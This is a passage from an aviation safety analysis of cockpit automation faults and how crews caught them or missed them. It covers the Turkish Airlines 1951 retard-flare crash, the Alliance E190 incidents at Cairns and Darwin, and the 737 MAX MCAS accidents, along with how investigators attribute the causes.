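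The 737's autothrottle has a landing mode, retard flare, that closes the thrust levers just before touchdown. It engages when four conditions hold together:

1. The radio height is below 27 feet.
2. The flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees.
3. The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
4. The autopilot is not capturing or holding a selected altitude.

The false height satisfied the first condition, and the crew's normal preparations for landing satisfied the next two. Only altitude hold, at 2,000 feet, still kept the mode from engaging. The accident then unfolded in less than two minutes:

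| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | The aircraft joined the localizer 5.5 nautical miles from the runway, still at 2,000 feet and about 170 feet above the glideslope. |
| By 10:24:23 | The crew selected vertical speed to descend to the glideslope. This ended altitude hold, the annunciation changed to RETARD, and the levers went to idle. |
| 10:24:46 | The autopilot captured the glideslope at about 1,300 feet, with the speed at 169 knots. |
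| 10:25:23 | At about 750 feet, the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. The autothrottle added no thrust, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the path. |
| 10:25:47 | At 460 feet, the stick shaker vibrated the control columns to warn of an approaching stall. |
| 10:25:56 | A pilot pushed the levers fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled. |

The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward as soon as the stick shaker started. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it three seconds after the warning began, but no one selected full thrust for another six seconds. About 350 feet remained, too little for a recovery.

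### A change that did not happen

The crew had more than 80 seconds between the RETARD annunciation and the stick shaker. For most of that time they wanted idle thrust, because the controller's heading had left them too high and they had to descend and slow down at the same time. The Board concluded that the line-up had masked the fault.

Sidney Dekker, who later co-wrote the Dutch survey of automation surprises, studied the crew's behaviour for the Board. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, points out that the crew would have had to notice the absence of a change, because the thrust stayed at idle when it should have risen at 144 knots. The annunciation RETARD was a clue, since vertical speed mode normally brings up MCP SPD. But the 737 also displays RETARD during an ordinary idle descent, when the autothrottle still protects the speed.

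The speed then fell from 144 to about 107 knots in 24 seconds, roughly 1.5 knots a second. The frame of the speed indicator changes colour and flashes at 126 knots, which at a steady rate of loss was about 12 seconds before the stick shaker. No warning sounded in the cockpit, and the pilots were finishing the landing checklist while the observer passed messages to and from the cabin. The Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning.

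After the accident, the Dutch Safety Board learned of four incidents involving the same fault in which the aircraft was already established on the glideslope. All four crews disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. A drop to idle thrust is plainly wrong on a settled approach, but it looked right on Flight 1951. This supports the Board's view of the line-up, although some of the four incidents happened after the accident, when Boeing had already alerted airlines.

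The Turkish crew knew that something was wrong with the left altimeter. Landing gear warnings had sounded several times during the descent, the captain had remarked "radio altimeter", and the observer mentioned the failure again on the final approach. Dekker argues that the crew could reasonably have believed flying on the right-hand autopilot isolated them from the fault, because Boeing's manuals and training did not tell pilots which altimeter the autothrottle used.

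How much blame the crew deserve is still disputed. Turkish Airlines required crews to abandon an approach in poor visibility if they had not completed their preparations by 1,000 feet, and this crew had not completed theirs. The Board treats this as a missed safeguard. Dekker finds no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed, and says each new cue suggested that the crew could safely continue. James Albright, a pilot, complains that the Board blamed Boeing and mentioned the crew "as if they were bystanders to the crash". The 1,000-foot rule is the best argument against the crew, because they could have followed it without understanding or even noticing the fault.

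### Relying on pilots to catch the fault

Boeing had known about the problem for years. In 2004, its safety review board considered two approaches on which negative radio heights had triggered retard flare, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because it believed pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. The authorities who certified the A320 had similarly assumed that pilots would correct a wrong descent target in time.

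The formula from the Strasbourg investigation, *e* × *m*, gives a rough check on that judgement. Boeing's records for the 737 Next Generation, the family that includes the 737-800, contain seven reports of false retard flare in about 44 million flight hours from 1999 to 2008, or one in 6.3 million hours. If we assume, for illustration, that one crew in 100 failed to catch it, there would be one accident in 630 million hours, which is worse than the limit of one in a billion.

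Crews did not report every case. Retard flare had engaged wrongly on the accident aircraft on 23 and 24 February, but neither crew recorded it, because the problem could not be reproduced on the ground or did not recur on the return flight. If pilots reported one case in ten, which is also an invented figure, the estimate becomes one accident in 63 million flight hours. The fleet was flying about eight million hours a year by 2008, so Boeing could have expected an accident roughly every eight years.

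From 2004, Boeing told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was already broken before departure, but it gave pilots no equivalent procedure for a failure in flight. Boeing explained that a checklist has to start from a failure that an alert identifies, and this one produced no alert. That is a fair point about checklists, but it also means that Boeing was relying on pilots to detect a fault that its equipment could not.

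Later software compares the two altimeters and blocks retard flare if they differ by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use it, and the Board's tests found that it did not always prevent the mode from activating falsely. Dekker criticises Boeing's advice after the accident, which in effect told crews to distrust the automation, watch it more closely and intervene earlier. He objects that this advice left a single faulty sensor able to remove the thrust.

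### Cairns: a right turn towards high ground

On the evening of 24 July 2025, an Alliance Airlines E190 took off from Cairns in northern Queensland, where high ground partly surrounds the airport. The departure procedure called for a left turn at 400 feet or the end of the runway, whichever came first, and then a track of 030 degrees. The position of that track over the ground depends on where the aircraft starts the turn and how tightly it turns, so the FMS has to predict it.

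ATSB's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026) traces what went wrong with the prediction. The aircraft was one of the two E190s with older software from the flap incidents. This software stops updating a track's position once the track becomes active. According to Honeywell, which made the avionics, the FMS ended the 400-foot leg too early and appeared to fix the next track before it could account for where the turn actually began. The stored track was therefore too wide.

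The first officer, flying by hand, turned more tightly than the FMS had calculated. As the aircraft turned left through a heading of 080 degrees, the flight director began to command a right turn. The first officer briefly followed it, easing the bank from 24 degrees to 10, and then continued left. When the aircraft was on the 030-degree track, the first officer engaged the autopilot in LNAV, and the aircraft turned right, towards the high ground, to join the stored track. The captain noticed and called for a left turn. The crew had changed to heading mode twelve seconds after the first officer engaged the autopilot.

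The first error was in execution, because the crew had the correct departure and a suitable mode. The flight director was already commanding the right turn when the first officer engaged the autopilot, which follows the same guidance in LNAV, so the crew had a warning. But they were also dealing with two radio altimeter alerts, in darkness, during a turn close to terrain.

Recorded tracks showed two earlier departures on which the same aircraft's FMS had placed the track too wide. Those crews followed the flight director, and their displays would have given them little reason to suspect an error because the aircraft was on the track the FMS had computed. At Cairns the fault became obvious only because the first officer flew a tighter turn than the FMS had predicted. Some of Alliance's E190s already had newer software that keeps updating the track during the turn, and the airline has since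 installed it on the rest.

### Darwin: a fault or a button

On 12 February 2025, another Alliance E190 was approaching Darwin after long diversions around storms. The captain, who was flying, had armed the approach mode, which should have captured the localizer and then the glideslope. The localizer mode became active at about 16:34:56 but dropped out within a second. This left the autopilot in its basic modes, which hold whatever bank and descent angle the aircraft has when they engage. The aircraft was banked 20 degrees to the right, so it kept turning away from the runway's centreline.

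ATSB's *Unstable approach involving Embraer E190, VH-UYO near Darwin Airport, Northern Territory* (2025) gives two possible explanations. The captain may have pressed the approach button a second time, which disarms the mode, or the displays may not yet have switched their navigation source from the FMS to the localizer, in which case the automation rejects the capture. Embraer thought the second explanation, a synchronisation fault, was the most likely cause.

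The captain recalled probably pressing the button again after receiving a second clearance for the approach. Air traffic control recordings put that clearance about 50 seconds after the mode had dropped out, so this recollection does not explain the event. The aircraft did not record presses of that button, so a press that caused the event cannot be ruled out, but it would have had to come within one second of the localizer capture.

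The data are too coarse to test Embraer's explanation, because the aircraft recorded the navigation source only every four seconds. The change to the localizer appears at 16:34:57, so it could have happened at any time in the preceding four seconds, before or after the capture. Honeywell said it could not tell from these data whether there had been a synchronisation problem. Investigators also had no cockpit voice recording, which might have shown when the crew first mentioned the modes.

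Rough odds can still be put on the two explanations. Let *f* be the chance of a synchronisation fault on one approach, *p* the chance that a pilot presses the button again by mistake, and *w* the chance that the press falls in the critical second. The odds of a fault against a press are

*f* / (*p* × *w*).

If pilots make this mistake on one approach in 1,000, and it is equally likely at any moment in a two-minute period (both numbers are invented), *p* × *w* is one in 120,000. The fault would then be the better explanation if it occurred more often than once in 120,000 approaches. Nobody knows whether it does, but Honeywell said it would find out whether other airlines had reported similar events.

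The ATSB named both possibilities but did not choose between them. In the five-step scheme, the first error lies either in choosing the mode or in execution, so any total has to leave it out or list it as undetermined. An E190 approach to Brisbane in May 2024 looked similar at first because the crew unexpectedly lost approach guidance. Australian Aviation's *Late-night button mix-up caused unstable approach on Alliance E-Jet* (2025) reports that the ATSB traced the problem to the crew's own mistake with a button.

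What happened next at Darwin is clearer. The airline's procedures required the captain to disconnect the autopilot, but the captain tried to recapture the approach through heading mode and did not re-arm the approach mode until about 600 feet above the airport. The aircraft swung to full-scale deviation on both sides of the localizer. At 1,000 feet it was 29 knots too fast and above the glideslope, with a takeoff flap setting selected by mistake. The crew corrected the flaps and landed without damage.

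### The 737 MAX: a function that nobody selected

The 737 MAX accidents are an extreme case because the pilots had neither programmed nor selected the function that failed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots had trimmed against it.

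MCAS had no target for pilots to check and no mode annunciation for them to read. Boeing had also left it out of the manuals that the Lion Air pilots used. It worked only in manual flight, so disconnecting the autopilot would not have helped. Crews could stop it by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser trim, but first they had to recognise the stabiliser as the problem while other warnings competed for their attention. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but could not move the stabiliser by hand at high speed, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

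Boeing's safety assessment had relied on pilots to recognise and counter unwanted stabiliser movement, much as its 2004 review had relied on them to notice a loss of speed. Crews therefore have to monitor for execution errors even when they have given the machine no instruction.

### Machine errors recorded as monitoring failures

The time available for monitoring varied, and the first cue was seldom the clearest:

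| Event | First cue | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | The RETARD annunciation | More than 80 seconds to the stall warning, the last 24 below the selected speed |
| Cairns | A flight director command to turn right | 12 seconds from engaging the autopilot to the change of mode |
| Darwin | Annunciations for the two basic modes | 20 seconds until the aircraft left the permitted approach path |

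At Darwin, the captain selected heading mode after 14 seconds, but the aircraft still went outside the limits. At Amsterdam, the crew had far longer, but the early cues matched what they expected. The number of seconds available is therefore a poor measure of how good a chance the crew had.

If the aircraft gives any cue, an investigator can truthfully write that the crew failed to monitor. The Board's conclusion on Flight 1951 cites both the altimeter and the crew's failure to watch the speed. A database that allowed only one cause per accident could leave out the altimeter, which would be an extreme form of the coding problem in incident databases. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* avoids this by filing the accident under aircraft operation, aircraft technical and air traffic management.

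A report's title can also omit a fault. The ATSB investigated the Cairns flight because the crew had forgotten to raise the landing gear and then raised it above the speed limit for retraction. The report treats the unexpected right turn as a distraction that kept the crew from noticing sooner that the gear was still down, so a search of titles for navigation faults would miss it. The ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025) gave both possible causes, but its lessons were about watching the modes and monitoring. That advice is sound whichever cause is right, though it can give readers the impression that the crew made the first error.

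Intermittent faults are harder to prove than crew lapses. After the Amsterdam crash, the left altimeter's computer passed its self-test, and the Board found no single root cause for the false heights. The recorders, however, captured the whole period in which the crew did not add thrust. Pilots' accounts have the opposite bias, since most pilots in the Dutch survey blamed a malfunction. The true share of execution errors probably lies between the accident findings and the pilots' answers, which are far apart.

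Recorded flight data can reveal errors that crews miss or don't report, because a computer can compare two altimeters on every flight whether or not a pilot notices a difference. The Dutch Safety Board made this comparison for the Turkish Airlines accident aircraft and found 148 false radio heights in 1,143 flights over ten months. Maintenance records listed 16 radio altimeter faults on the aircraft over 14 months, so crews had reported at most about one in nine. The airline already had the flight data but did not use them as a main source for maintenance.
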